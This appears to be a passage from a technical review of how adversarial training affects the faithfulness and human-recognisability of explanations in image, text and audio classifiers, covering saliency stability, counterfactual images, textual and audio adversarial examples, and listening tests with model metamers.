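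Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers, so they were using the digit. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both the digit and the square pattern, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call feature leakage, in which the standard network's gradient highlights places where a digit could appear in other images, even if the current image has no digit there. When the researchers placed the digit at the top of every image, the standard network's gradient stopped highlighting the square pattern.

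The mechanism is easier to see in a smaller dataset, where each input has ten values, all zero except for a signal of +1 or −1 in one of the first five positions. The sign of the signal is the label. A network can classify these inputs perfectly by adding up the first five values. The gradient of this sum is 1 in all five positions, although only the position with the signal contributed to the answer. Shah and colleagues prove that an idealised, infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have this kind of gradient after standard training, and a network with 10,000 hidden neurons behaved the same way.

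Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 0.35, the limit in their experiment. The attacker can lower the sum from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, which reverses the answer. A network can resist by ignoring the part of each value that lies within 0.35 of zero. The attacker can then reduce the signal to 0.65, but it still contributes 0.30, and the other positions contribute nothing. The gradient of this rule is zero at every position except the signal. The rule is only an illustration, but the gradient of the adversarially trained network in the experiment also clearly singled out the signal.

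The standard network's gradient is correct as a derivative. It reflects the fact that a digit placed over the square pattern could change the answer. Shah and colleagues accept this but warn that someone looking at the gradient map would conclude that the network had used the pattern. Adversarial training brings the gradient closer to showing what the network used, which is how people interpret it.

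This is the best evidence that robust networks have more faithful explanations as well as clearer ones, because it doesn't depend on retraining or on anyone's opinion of the pictures. Integrated gradients and four other attribution methods gave the same result as raw gradients, highlighting the square pattern in standard networks but not in robust ones. However, the images are very simple, and photographs rarely divide so clearly into useful and useless regions.

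### Stable explanations

Researchers often want an explanation to stay similar when the image changes slightly, but Shah and colleagues point out that this stability is different from faithfulness. A map that is identical for every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing. If a network behaves erratically when the image changes slightly, a faithful explanation of it must also change erratically.

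Bhusal and colleagues measured stability in two ways and got opposite results. In the first, they added random noise to an image without changing the network's answer and compared the saliency maps before and after. Adversarial training made the two maps more alike. The second measure, relative output stability, takes the change in the class scores into account:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\;\frac{\big\lVert\,(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))\,/\,\phi(x)\,\big\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

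Here φ(x) is the attribution, z(x) is the list of class scores before the softmax, and x′ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted class. The constant ε_min prevents division by zero. Lower values are better, but adversarial training raised the value for raw gradients from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the explanations of robust networks can change even when the output barely changes.

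The formula could account for at least part of this increase. If adversarial training halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the scores to a quarter, the ratio doubles, even though the map has become steadier. The formula also divides each pixel's change by its original attribution, so an increase of 0.1 counts as 20% for a pixel that starts at 0.5 but 10,000% for one that starts at 0.001. Adversarial training makes maps sparser, so they probably contain more of these tiny values. The higher ratio is therefore weak evidence that the maps became less stable.

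Bhusal and colleagues tried to lower the ratio by inserting a smoothing block after the network's first block of layers. The smoothing block blurs the first block's output with a Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred channels and adds the result to the unblurred output. For raw gradients, smoothing lowered the ratio to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.77 on ImageNette, with a smaller drop, to 2.54, on CIFAR-10. The maps stayed about as sparse as before.

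The ratio also depends on the filter. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian filter lowered it from 9.19 to 8.56, but a mean filter raised it to 10.18 and a median filter to 11.94.

### What 65 participants preferred

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student saw 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a map from each of the three networks, in random order and without knowing which network produced which map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

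The average rating for sufficient information was 2.08 for standard networks, 2.99 for adversarially trained ones and 3.33 for those with smoothing. The average ratings for trust were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% the standard network's. Many described the standard maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete.

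The ratings are good evidence that people with some training in the field find robust networks' maps more plausible, but such ratings are not evidence of faithfulness. Some raters praised the smoothed maps for matching the object better, which doesn't show that the maps match what the network uses.

Higher trust didn't go with higher accuracy either. On clean images from these two datasets, standard networks had error rates of about 10%, compared with about 20% for the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks resisted attacks much better, but the students weren't rating their resistance to attacks.

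### Counterfactual images built with a robust network

Instead of highlighting pixels, an explanation can show how an image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. The usual way to find such a counterfactual image is to solve

$$\min_{x}\; r(x^{*},x)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(x),y'\big)$$

where x* is the original image, f is the classifier, y′ is the new answer and r measures the distance between the two images. The loss ℓ is small when f gives the new answer, and λ sets its weight. If r is the ordinary distance between pixel values, the solution is usually just an adversarial example.

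Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, explain a standard classifier but measure the distance between images with a second network, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet. Two images count as close if they produce similar representations in several of the second network's layers.

To turn a cat into a dog, they first convert a photograph of the cat and one of a dog into codes for StyleGAN, an image generator. They connect the codes by a path of intermediate images, which they adjust until the robust network's representations change smoothly along it. They then stop holding the dog end of the path fixed and move it towards the cat, increasing λ over time so that the standard classifier keeps classifying the image at that end as a dog. The final image shows a dog in much the same pose and lighting as the cat.

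In tests on animal photographs, 95% of the final images got the intended answer, compared with 92% to 98% for four earlier methods. Their average distance from the originals was 0.31, compared with 1.75 to 2.90 for the others. Zaher and colleagues sensibly measured this distance with a different robust network from the one that made the images, but the comparison still depends on robust networks measuring similarity well. One of the earlier methods stayed closer to the originals by ordinary pixel distance.

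Zaher and colleagues say that their images explain the standard classifier, not the robust network. They are right in that the standard classifier classifies the final image differently, but it would also do so for countless other images, including some that still look exactly like the cat. The robust network, the generator and the photograph of the dog largely determine which of these images people see.

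When an image of a cat is changed into one of a dog, the ears, muzzle and fur change, along with any faint patterns that accompany them. If the standard classifier's prediction changed because of the faint patterns, a person looking at the image would still attribute the change to the ears. Ilyas and colleagues' warning about tidied-up explanations seems to apply here too.

The robust network's distance may not be what prevents adversarial examples. Robust networks barely react to small adversarial changes, so by this measure an adversarially altered cat image would be very close to the original. The real photograph of a dog at the other end of the path is probably just as important, and Zaher and colleagues call this starting point critical. Yet any accurate classifier would call that photograph a dog, so two classifiers that use different features could produce similar explanations. A useful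 test would be to train a classifier to depend on a known faint pattern and check whether its counterfactual images reveal the pattern.

The alternative is to explain a robust classifier directly. Zaher and colleagues applied a simple search in the generator's codes to both a robust and a standard classifier. The images for the robust classifier were much more realistic, though less so than those from their own method. The robust classifier's sensitivities guide this search, so it doesn't need a second network to identify meaningful changes. But the resulting images explain only the robust classifier, which doesn't help someone using the standard one.

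## Why might the effect depend on the kind of data?

In two sentences of a position paper, Cresswell claims that robust features are often easier to interpret in images, but that in other kinds of data they do not match patterns that people perceive. For such data, Cresswell writes, adversarial training can lead to "unexplainable behaviours and reduced explanation fidelity".

An explanation can be faithful to a model even if it matches human perception poorly. For example, if a model recognises speakers by an inaudible hum, an explanation that identifies the hum is faithful, although nobody could make sense of it by listening.

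Cresswell also concentrates on harmful interactions between goals, while acknowledging that helpful ones exist. The paper pairs up five goals, including privacy, fairness and robustness, and gives examples of how pursuing each goal can damage each of the others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues were more cautious even about images. In 2020 they wrote that the representations of robust networks seem closer to human intuition, but treated this as a hypothesis still to be confirmed.

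### What the cited studies measured

For the mismatch, Cresswell cites one study of text and one of sound. In the text study, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang attacked models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. They added a sentence to the paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model correctly answered "John Elway", but it changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" after they added a sentence at the end about a Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Across 16 models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on a 100-point scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words. People's scores fell by only 3.4 points when the added sentence was chosen at random from the suitable ones.

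Jia and Liang also retrained one model on paragraphs with added sentences. Its score under the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they put the sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 without retraining. They suspect the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

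This is the closest that either study comes to supporting the claim, since a model that ignores the last sentence can withstand the attack but doesn't read the way people do. However, Jia and Liang generated the sentences before training began, while adversarial training keeps searching for the input changes that most harm the current model. They also measured only answer accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's features or explanations became harder to interpret.

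In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, by adding a quiet disturbance to recordings. They chose ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 recordings, and the attack produced the exact phrase every time. On average, the disturbance's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about 3% of its amplitude. DeepSpeech had not been trained adversarially, and Carlini and Wagner didn't measure interpretability. They remark that all the defences they knew of had been evaluated only on images.

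Both studies show that standard models can fail on inputs that hardly trouble people, but so can standard image classifiers, as the panda photograph shows. That photograph isn't evidence that robust image features are unreadable, so a nearly inaudible attack isn't evidence that robust audio features are unreadable either.

For the loss of fidelity, Cresswell cites a 2025 journal article by Dehua Zhou and colleagues, *Advancing explainability of adversarial trained convolutional neural networks for robust engineering applications*. Judging by its title, the article is about improving explanations of convolutional networks, which are best known for their use on images, so it is an unlikely source for a claim about text or sound. For the effect of adversarial training on representations, Cresswell cites two works, by Tsipras and colleagues and by Zhang and Zhu, both of which report experiments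 on images. The claim may still be right, but these citations don't establish it.

### What photographs have that other data may lack

The effect may depend on the kind of data because it appeared in images under three conditions. People ignore the changes the attacker is allowed to make, a small step along the gradient leads to another valid image, and people can understand the raw input by looking at it. Other kinds of data may fail to meet one or more of these conditions.

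Jia and Liang point out that changing a single word can change what a sentence means, whereas faint noise can't change what a photograph shows. They compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with a sentence in which another man moves there in 1881. The sentences differ by only two words but state different facts. If a developer let an attacker change any two words and trained a model to keep its answer the same, the model would learn to ignore names and dates.

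An attacker needs a list of permitted changes, which differs for each kind of data. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, allow synonyms in text, DNA changes that leave the encoded protein the same, and relabelled points in a graph. When they attacked a classifier of Yelp reviews by replacing about 10% of the words, its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random replacements left it at 94.5%. Human raters classified the original and altered texts about equally well.

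Synonym swaps are more noticeable than pixel noise. In one spam message, an attack replaced "application" with "petition", "accepted" with "recognized" and "loan" with "borrower". The classifier went from 100% confidence that the message was spam to 89% confidence that it wasn't. A person would probably still call it spam, but would notice the odd wording.

The changes may not need to be imperceptible, though. Kaur and colleagues got readable gradients by training image networks on visible noise. Perhaps it's enough that people can still recognise the class after the change. In text, swapping words using a good list of synonyms could meet this condition.

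For sound, Carlini and Wagner limit the loudest point of the disturbance relative to the loudest point of the recording, and concede that this may not be a perfect measure. If a recording peaks at an amplitude of 10,000 and the limit is −31 decibels, the attacker may change any sample by up to about 280, even in a pause where the recording stays below 100. The limit is the same in the pause as under loud speech, although people would hear the disturbance much more easily in the pause.

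**Small steps to valid inputs.** A waveform is a list of numbers, 16,000 per second in these recordings, and any such list within the allowed range can be played as a sound. An attacker can therefore follow the gradient, as with pixels. But when Carlini and Wagner took a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in the panda attack, the loss for the target phrase soon stopped falling as the step grew. They could make the transcription wrong this way but couldn't make it match a phrase they chose. They attribute this to the network's many recurrent steps and its conversion of the waveform into frequencies. Explanations of readable gradients that assume a nearly linear loss may therefore hold over a smaller range in speech recognisers than in image classifiers.

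A word can't be changed by a small amount, because nothing lies between "good" and "great". Kuleshov and colleagues try every permitted replacement of one word, keep the versions that fool the model most, and repeat. A 100-word review with five synonyms per word has 500 versions to test for each replacement, so ten replacements take about 5,000 runs of the model. By comparison, PGD took seven steps on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training needs new examples at every training step, so Jia and Liang considered it infeasible where only slow attacks are available.

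An attacker can shift a word's embedding instead of searching for changes to the text, but the shifted vector usually doesn't match any word. A model trained on these vectors may become robust to inputs that no text can produce.

**Inputs that people can read.** Carlini and Wagner plotted 500 samples of a recording over the attacked version. The two curves look nearly the same, even though the network transcribes the two recordings as different phrases. People understand recordings by listening to them, so a plotted gradient could look like static even if the network had learned something recognisable.

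A plot of a model's gradient can be unreadable because of how the data is displayed, even if the model has learned features that people could interpret. Suppose a developer rearranges the pixels of every photograph in the same random order before training a network whose design doesn't take into account which pixels are neighbours. The network can learn exactly what it would have learned from the original photographs, but its gradient will look like static until someone puts the pixels back in order.

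### Five kinds of input compared

Audio models often work with spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. The attacker may change either the waveform or the spectrogram, and the two choices meet the conditions to different degrees.

If the spectrogram uses a logarithmic scale, the limit on changes can match human hearing more closely, because loud parts can change more than quiet ones. For example, if every value may rise by 1 decibel, roughly the smallest difference in level that people notice, an amplitude of 1,000 may rise to about 1,122 and an amplitude of 10 only to about 11.2. But the time slices usually overlap, so their values depend on each other, and changing them separately can give a spectrogram that no sound would produce. To hear the result, the experimenter has to find a sound whose spectrogram is close to it.

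| What the attacker changes | Do people ignore the allowed changes? | Is a slightly changed input valid? | Can people read the raw input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes, if the limit is small | Yes | Yes, by looking |
| Waveform | Partly; quiet passages are a problem | Yes | By listening |
| Spectrogram | Largely, if the limit follows hearing | Often only approximately | Partly by looking; by listening after conversion |
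| Tokens | Only for selected changes, such as synonyms | There are no small steps | Yes |
| Embeddings | People don't perceive them | Usually matches no word | No |

### Predictions

The conditions were chosen to fit existing results on images, so the only new prediction for images is that the effect should weaken when a condition fails. Srinivas and colleagues found something like this when very strong robust training made gradients less readable again.

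For audio, the effect should be partial. People should recognise more in synthetic sounds generated from an adversarially trained network than in those from a standard one, and a 2023 listening experiment found that adversarial training made audio features more recognisable. However, plots of waveform gradients should remain hard to read.

The effect should also depend on which representation of the data the attacker changes, such as the waveform or the spectrogram of a sound. If ℓ∞ training makes gradients sparse in audio models, as Lunk and colleagues found for images, a waveform gradient would have only a few non-zero samples and would sound like a few clicks. In a spectrogram, a few non-zero values would correspond to short tones, which are closer to the components of speech and music. Training against spectrogram attacks might therefore give more recognisable features.

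The difference should shrink for ℓ₂ attacks on the raw frequency components. A suitably scaled Fourier transform, which converts a waveform into these components, preserves the ℓ₂ size of a change, so the same limit allows the same changes in both forms. This no longer holds once the spectrogram discards the timing of the waves or takes logarithms. Researchers could test how much the set of allowed changes matters by training one copy of a network against changes to the waveform and another against changes to the spectrogram, then asking listeners to identify sounds generated from each. If listeners identify both sets of sounds equally well when the networks are similarly robust, the match between the attack and human hearing probably matters less than this argument assumes.

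The effect seen in images has no direct counterpart in text, because people can't view a gradient over words as a picture or change one text smoothly into another. They can still check whether a model relies on sensible words, and adversarial training might help it do so.

Kuleshov and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples in text come from accidental links between words and labels. Suppose 10,000 words are unrelated to whether a review is positive, and each occurs in five training reviews, with positive and negative reviews equally common. By chance, about 625 of them would occur only in positive or only in negative reviews. A standard model may learn to use these words. If an attacker can replace such a word with a synonym that has no accidental link, training against the attack favors using the meaning the synonyms share over using the link.

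The change would be less dramatic than in images because the unhelpful features in this example are ordinary words, which people could read even before adversarial training. They would see "petition" highlighted and wonder why, whereas the gradient of a standard image classifier often shows nothing recognisable.

Training against embedding attacks gives the least reason to expect readable features. The changes don't correspond to anything people perceive, and the individual numbers in the gradient have no meaning on their own. Researchers can combine these numbers into one score per word, and adversarial training may well change which words score highest, but the argument gives no basis for predicting whether people will find the new ranking more sensible.

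The argument doesn't imply that fidelity will fall for any of the five inputs. Cresswell's example of an explanation method is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour near an input. For LIME, fidelity means how well the linear model matches the network there. Etmann and colleagues found that their more robust ImageNet networks behaved more like linear classifiers. Adversarial training might therefore raise fidelity for images and sound, if LIME tests only small changes. In text, LIME has to remove at least one whole word at a time, which can be a much larger change than a small shift of an embedding. Robustness to small embedding shifts therefore gives little reason to expect fidelity to rise or fall.

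## Can people recognise what robust audio models have learned?

People can recognise what robust audio models have learned to some extent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated sounds from standard and adversarially trained speech recognisers and asked listeners which word they heard. Listeners recognised more words for most of the adversarially trained networks than for the standard ones. At least for speech, this goes against Cresswell's claim that robust features outside images don't match what people perceive. The study doesn't test whether explanations of these networks are faithful.

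### From noise to a metamer

The sounds were model metamers, which a chosen layer barely distinguishes from natural recordings. To make one, Feather and colleagues played a recording x to the network and stored the layer's activations A(x). They then started from faint random noise x′ and adjusted it by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x'}\;\frac{\lVert A(x)-A(x')\rVert}{\lVert A(x)\rVert}$$

This took 24,000 steps per sound, with the network's weights held fixed. Two sounds that match at one layer also match at every later layer, so the network gives both the same label.

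Suppose a layer kept only two numbers, the total energy in low frequencies and the total energy in high frequencies. A recording of the word "seven" and a steady hiss with the same two totals would be metamers for that layer. If people can't hear "seven" in the hiss, the layer has discarded information they need to recognise the word.

The method resembles the image inversion of Engstrom and colleagues, but here people judged the results. Feather and colleagues added no constraint to make the sounds more natural. They kept a metamer only if the network gave it the right word and its activations matched the original's much more closely than the activations of random pairs of training clips matched each other. Most matches were very close, so failed optimisation can't explain why people didn't recognise a metamer.

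### The networks and the listening test

Both networks in the study begin with a cochleagram, a picture of sound modelled on the inner ear. It shows how strong each frequency band is from moment to moment. McDermott (2021) describes the standard method in lecture slides. A set of filters splits the sound into narrow frequency bands, much as different places along the cochlea respond to different frequencies. A nonlinear function then transforms the output, usually compressing loud sounds. If it raises each amplitude to the power 0.3, for example, a sound with ten times the amplitude gets only about twice the value.

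Training changes only the layers after the cochleagram stage. One network, CochResNet50, uses the ResNet-50 architecture for these layers, and the other, CochCNN9, uses a simpler convolutional network with nine stages. Both learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip.

The listeners did the same task. Feather and colleagues chose 400 clips of clean speech, each with a different word in the middle, and made metamers of them from several stages of each network. Each listener heard only one version of each clip, either the original or a metamer, and typed one of 793 possible words, so random guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time. Each main experiment had 20 listeners, who took part online after passing a headphone test and a short trial run. They recognised natural clips about as well as people in an earlier laboratory test, who got 86% right.

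### What listeners recognised

For standard networks, people's ability to recognise metamers fell sharply from early stages to late ones. Late-stage metamers sounded like noise, although the networks still assigned them the right words. In most of the networks Feather and colleagues studied, metamers from early stages were fully recognisable, so the loss seems to come from the trained layers rather than the cochleagram.

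Feather and colleagues then trained versions of both networks against attacks on the waveform. In four of five cases, listeners recognised the adversarially trained network's metamers significantly better than the standard network's. The exception was CochResNet50 trained with an ℓ₂ limit of 1, which showed no detectable difference (P = 0.59).

The exception, CochResNet50 trained with an ℓ₂ limit of 1, had the loosest waveform limit in the study. The same network improved with an ℓ₂ limit of 0.5 and with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.002, which allows an ℓ₂ change of at most 0.4 in a two-second clip of 40,000 samples. Perhaps a limit of 1 was too large for this network. Srinivas and colleagues found that very strong robust training made image gradients less readable. But CochCNN9 improved with a limit of 1, and a single exception is weak evidence for any explanation.

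Adversarial training improved recognition more when the attacker changed the cochleagram instead of the waveform. In every case, listeners recognised metamers from networks trained on cochleagram attacks better than those from the standard network or from networks trained on waveform attacks.

As a control, Feather and colleagues trained networks on random changes of the same type and size as the adversarial ones. This didn't bring the same benefit, whether the changes were to the waveform or the cochleagram, so adding small amounts of noise to the training data is not enough.

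The table gives effect sizes, measured as partial η², for the audio experiments and the matching image experiments. Partial η² compares the average effect of the training method with how much that effect varied between participants. The two are equal at 0.5, and values near 1 mean a large and consistent effect.

| What the attacker changed in training | Significant gains over standard training | Effect size against standard training | Effect size against random changes |
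|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 4 of 5 | Above 0.33 in four cases, 0.015 in the fifth | Above 0.20 |
| Cochleagram | All | Above 0.84 | Above 0.88 |
| Image pixels | 5 of 5 | Above 0.85 | Above 0.86 |

By this measure, training on cochleagram attacks helped listeners about as consistently as training on pixel attacks helped viewers. The measure doesn't show how many more words people recognised, and the two tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

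### The same test on images

In the visual half of the study, people saw an image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "chair". Feather and colleagues first tested ten standard networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. For all ten, people's recognition of the metamers fell to near chance by the last stages. Networks trained without labels did no better at these stages.

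Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in all five networks tested. This result fills a gap in the earlier evidence from images, which relied on researchers' own impressions, and rules out some simpler explanations of the effect.

One such explanation is that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained on stylised photographs, which makes networks rely less on texture. These networks' metamers were as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks. The shift from texture to shape that Zhang and Zhu measured therefore probably does not explain why robust networks' metamers are recognisable.

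Smoothness seems to explain only part of why people recognise the metamers of robust networks more easily than those of standard networks. Feather and colleagues generated metamers from a standard network with an added smoothness constraint. People recognised these better than metamers made without the constraint, but not as well as metamers from a robust network.

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes didn't help here either. Kaur and colleagues did get readable gradients by training on random noise, but they used far more of it.

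### Why robustness doesn't predict recognition

Across 17 audio networks, those that resisted attacks better also had more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.63). This correlation came from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest, and there was no obvious relationship among the adversarially trained networks themselves.

Feather and colleagues found the same pattern for images, where they had more networks to compare. The correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73 across 26 networks, some of them adversarially trained. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31 and not significant (P = 0.099), even though the networks varied considerably on both measures. However, 25 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

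Two other image networks show that similarly robust models can have very different metamers. Both are variants of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and resist attacks better than the original. One blurs the signal slightly before each reduction in resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. The other starts with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex, with noise added to their output during training. People recognised the first network's metamers much better than the second's, mainly those from intermediate stages.

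*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception (2021)* reports that adding noise to the cochleagram also made networks for the same word task more robust, even when the noise was present only during training. A listening test with metamers from these networks would help determine whether robustness from noise brings the same benefit for sound as adversarial training.

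Adversarial robustness and recognisable metamers depend on different things, which may explain why a network can have one without the other. A robust network gives the same answer to inputs that people can't tell apart, but it can also give the same answer to a clear word and a burst of hiss. Salvatore and colleagues similarly found that image networks that resisted many attacks still confidently classified noise as an animal.

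Adversarial training seems to remove insensitivity peculiar to one network. Feather and colleagues played each audio network's metamers to the other networks. Other networks classified metamers from adversarially trained networks more easily than those from the standard network, and the stages whose metamers they classified well were also the ones whose metamers people recognised. If adversarial training had mainly introduced new peculiarities, the other networks should have done worse on the metamers from adversarially trained networks.

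*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers (2025)* supports this with images. Late-layer metamers of single networks were unrecognisable. But metamers that matched several networks at once couldn't depend on the peculiarities of just one, and they could look natural, whether the networks were standard or robust.

These differences are hard to detect with ordinary sounds. Across the 17 audio networks, those with more recognisable metamers were no better or worse at predicting auditory cortex activity in people listening to natural sounds (ρ = −0.06). *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness (2025)* also reports that a standard audio network and one trained on cochleagram attacks gave very similar predictions of brain activity, measured in scans of 30 people.

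### What recognisable metamers can establish

Adversarial training brought the networks closer to human perception, but many late-stage metamers remained unrecognisable for both sound and images. In every network tested, people recognised natural inputs much better than late-stage metamers.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the originals. A network can therefore pass at an early stage just because it hasn't discarded much information yet. Similarly, a robust network's metamers might be more recognisable because the network keeps more information of every kind, not specifically the patterns that people use.

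A recognisable metamer shows that the layer as a whole retains enough for a person to identify the word, but not that any single number in the layer corresponds to something like a vowel or a rise in pitch. Engstrom and colleagues looked for patterns corresponding to individual numbers in image networks. To do the same for robust audio networks, researchers would need listeners to describe sounds that each make one number large.

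The audio evidence is also limited to two architectures with the same kind of front end and to one task, recognising single words in English speech. Results might differ for music, animal calls and machine noise, particularly on tasks that people do poorly.

### Why does it matter where the attacker makes the change?

The larger gains from cochleagram attacks fit the argument that adversarial training works best when the attacker can make only changes that people ignore. A cochleagram models the ear's frequency analysis, so limiting changes to its values may match what people notice better than limiting changes to the waveform.

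The compression in the cochleagram partly helps. With the power of 0.3 from the earlier example, suppose the attacker may raise any value by 0.1. In a loud band with an amplitude of 1, this raises the value from 1 to 1.1 and the amplitude to about 1.37, an increase of 3 decibels. In a quiet band with an amplitude of 0.001, the same rise in value increases the amplitude to about 0.007, or by 17 decibels. People would probably hear the change in the quiet band more easily. If the attacker could instead add the same amplitude to both bands, the quiet band would become about 51 decibels louder.

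Recent listening tests confirm that simple distance measures are poor predictors of how similar sounds seem to people. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, distorted music clips in six ways and asked 200 volunteers how similar the results sounded to the originals. In one test, volunteers heard two distorted versions and chose the one closer to the original. The table shows how well some existing measures agreed with those choices. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking.

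| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Power of the recording and of the change | 0.26 |
| Log-spectral distance | Spectra on a logarithmic scale | 0.32 |
| PEMO-Q | Output of a model of human hearing | 0.31 |
| Fréchet audio distance with MERT | Representations from a music network | 0.44 |

For a given recording, the signal-to-noise ratio depends only on the ℓ₂ size of the change, so its low correlation is evidence against ordinary ℓ₂ limits on the waveform. However, measures that compare spectra or use a model of hearing did only slightly better. We might expect a bigger difference if the advantage of cochleagram attacks came from a closer match with hearing.

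The comparison isn't decisive, because Liu and colleagues didn't test distance between cochleagrams. They also used music rather than speech, and their distortions included changes of up to 20% in speed and five semitones in pitch. Speeding up a song slightly puts its waveform out of step with the original, which greatly lowers the signal-to-noise ratio even if the song sounds much the same. An attacker with a small ε couldn't make such a change, so the correlations may be weak evidence about the small changes that matter in adversarial training.

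Liu and colleagues then trained their own representation to agree with human judgements, which raised the correlation to 0.65. Adversarial training with attacks limited by distance in this representation also produced more robust music classifiers. In a genre task, accuracy under attack was 46.5%, compared with 33.0% after training with ordinary norm limits. The evaluation probably favoured the new method, since it also used attacks designed around perception. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether people could recognise what the classifiers had learned.

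The cochleagram's advantage may come from the wider variety of changes that the trained layers have to withstand, rather than from anything to do with hearing. An attacker who changes the waveform can only produce cochleagrams that some sound would produce, while one who changes the cochleagram directly can alter each value separately. Feather and colleagues describe the result as a possible benefit of attacking an intermediate stage rather than the input.

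The limits could also have differed in strength, since an ℓ₂ limit of 1 means something different for a waveform than for a cochleagram. Robustness and recognition were only weakly linked, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by restricting the cochleagram attacker to changes that a real sound could produce. If the advantage disappeared, it probably came from the freedom to alter values separately. Researchers could also train an image network against attacks on an intermediate layer, which add no model of human perception. If this made metamers more recognisable than training against pixel attacks does, the cochleagram's similarity to the ear would be a less likely explanation.

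### Are explanations of robust audio models faithful?

A search of work up to 2026 found no tests of whether attributions are faithful in adversarially trained audio models, although Bhusal and colleagues ran such tests on image networks. The metamer study can't answer this question, because metamers only show what a network ignores. A poor attribution method could produce a misleading saliency map even for a network whose metamers are perfectly recognisable.

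Researchers have studied adversarial training and explanations of audio models separately. For example, Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal adversarially trained networks to recognise environmental sounds, such as city street noise (*Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, 2020). They measured the networks' accuracy and how large a change an attacker needed to fool them, but not what the networks had learned or how well they could be explained.

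Most work on explanations uses standard networks. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) trains a second network to select the parts of a spectrogram that a classifier needs. It then turns those parts back into sound, so people can listen to the explanation instead of reading a plot. In a test with 50 kinds of environmental sound, the classifier gave its original answer for 42% of clips when it received only the selected parts, compared with 7% when the parts of the spectrogram were weighted by the raw gradient instead.

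This comparison favours the new method because Paissan and colleagues train the second network to preserve the classifier's confidence on the selected parts and reduce it on the rest, an objective that gradient methods lack. Another study suggests that the gradient methods' low scores may also reflect how the test applies the maps.

In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) added a short burst of noise to recordings of speech and trained a network to detect it. In their example, the saliency map clearly marked the burst. Yet such a map can score poorly on a test that removes the marked parts and measures the drop in the network's output. If the map gives the burst a weight of 0.6, the test removes only 60% of it, and the network easily detects the rest.

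To avoid this, Gupta and colleagues tested detectors of synthetic speech by removing whole phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. For one speech generator, FastSpeech2, removing the phonemes ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered the detector's output by 0.35, compared with 0.001 for the original map. But removing random phonemes lowered it by 0.27, so most of the improvement came from removing whole phonemes rather than from the information in the map.

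This problem would complicate a comparison between standard and adversarially trained audio networks. Adversarial training tends to make gradients smaller and, for ℓ∞ attacks, sparser, so a test that removes sound in proportion to its attribution could give the two networks different scores even if their attribution maps were equally accurate.

More recent work has not answered this question. *Listening with Attention* (2026) tests explanations of speech recognisers by adding or removing the highest-ranked moments of a recording, but calls the results proxy evidence and includes no user study. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) finds that attribution maps for detectors of synthetic audio can change substantially while the prediction stays the same, but does not test adversarially trained models.

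A better test would use sounds in which the experimenter knows what the network should rely on. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification (2021)* does this with a classifier that detects singing. The experimenters make adversarial changes to parts of a song and check whether LIME explanations find them. They use adversarial examples to test the explanations, not to train the classifier.

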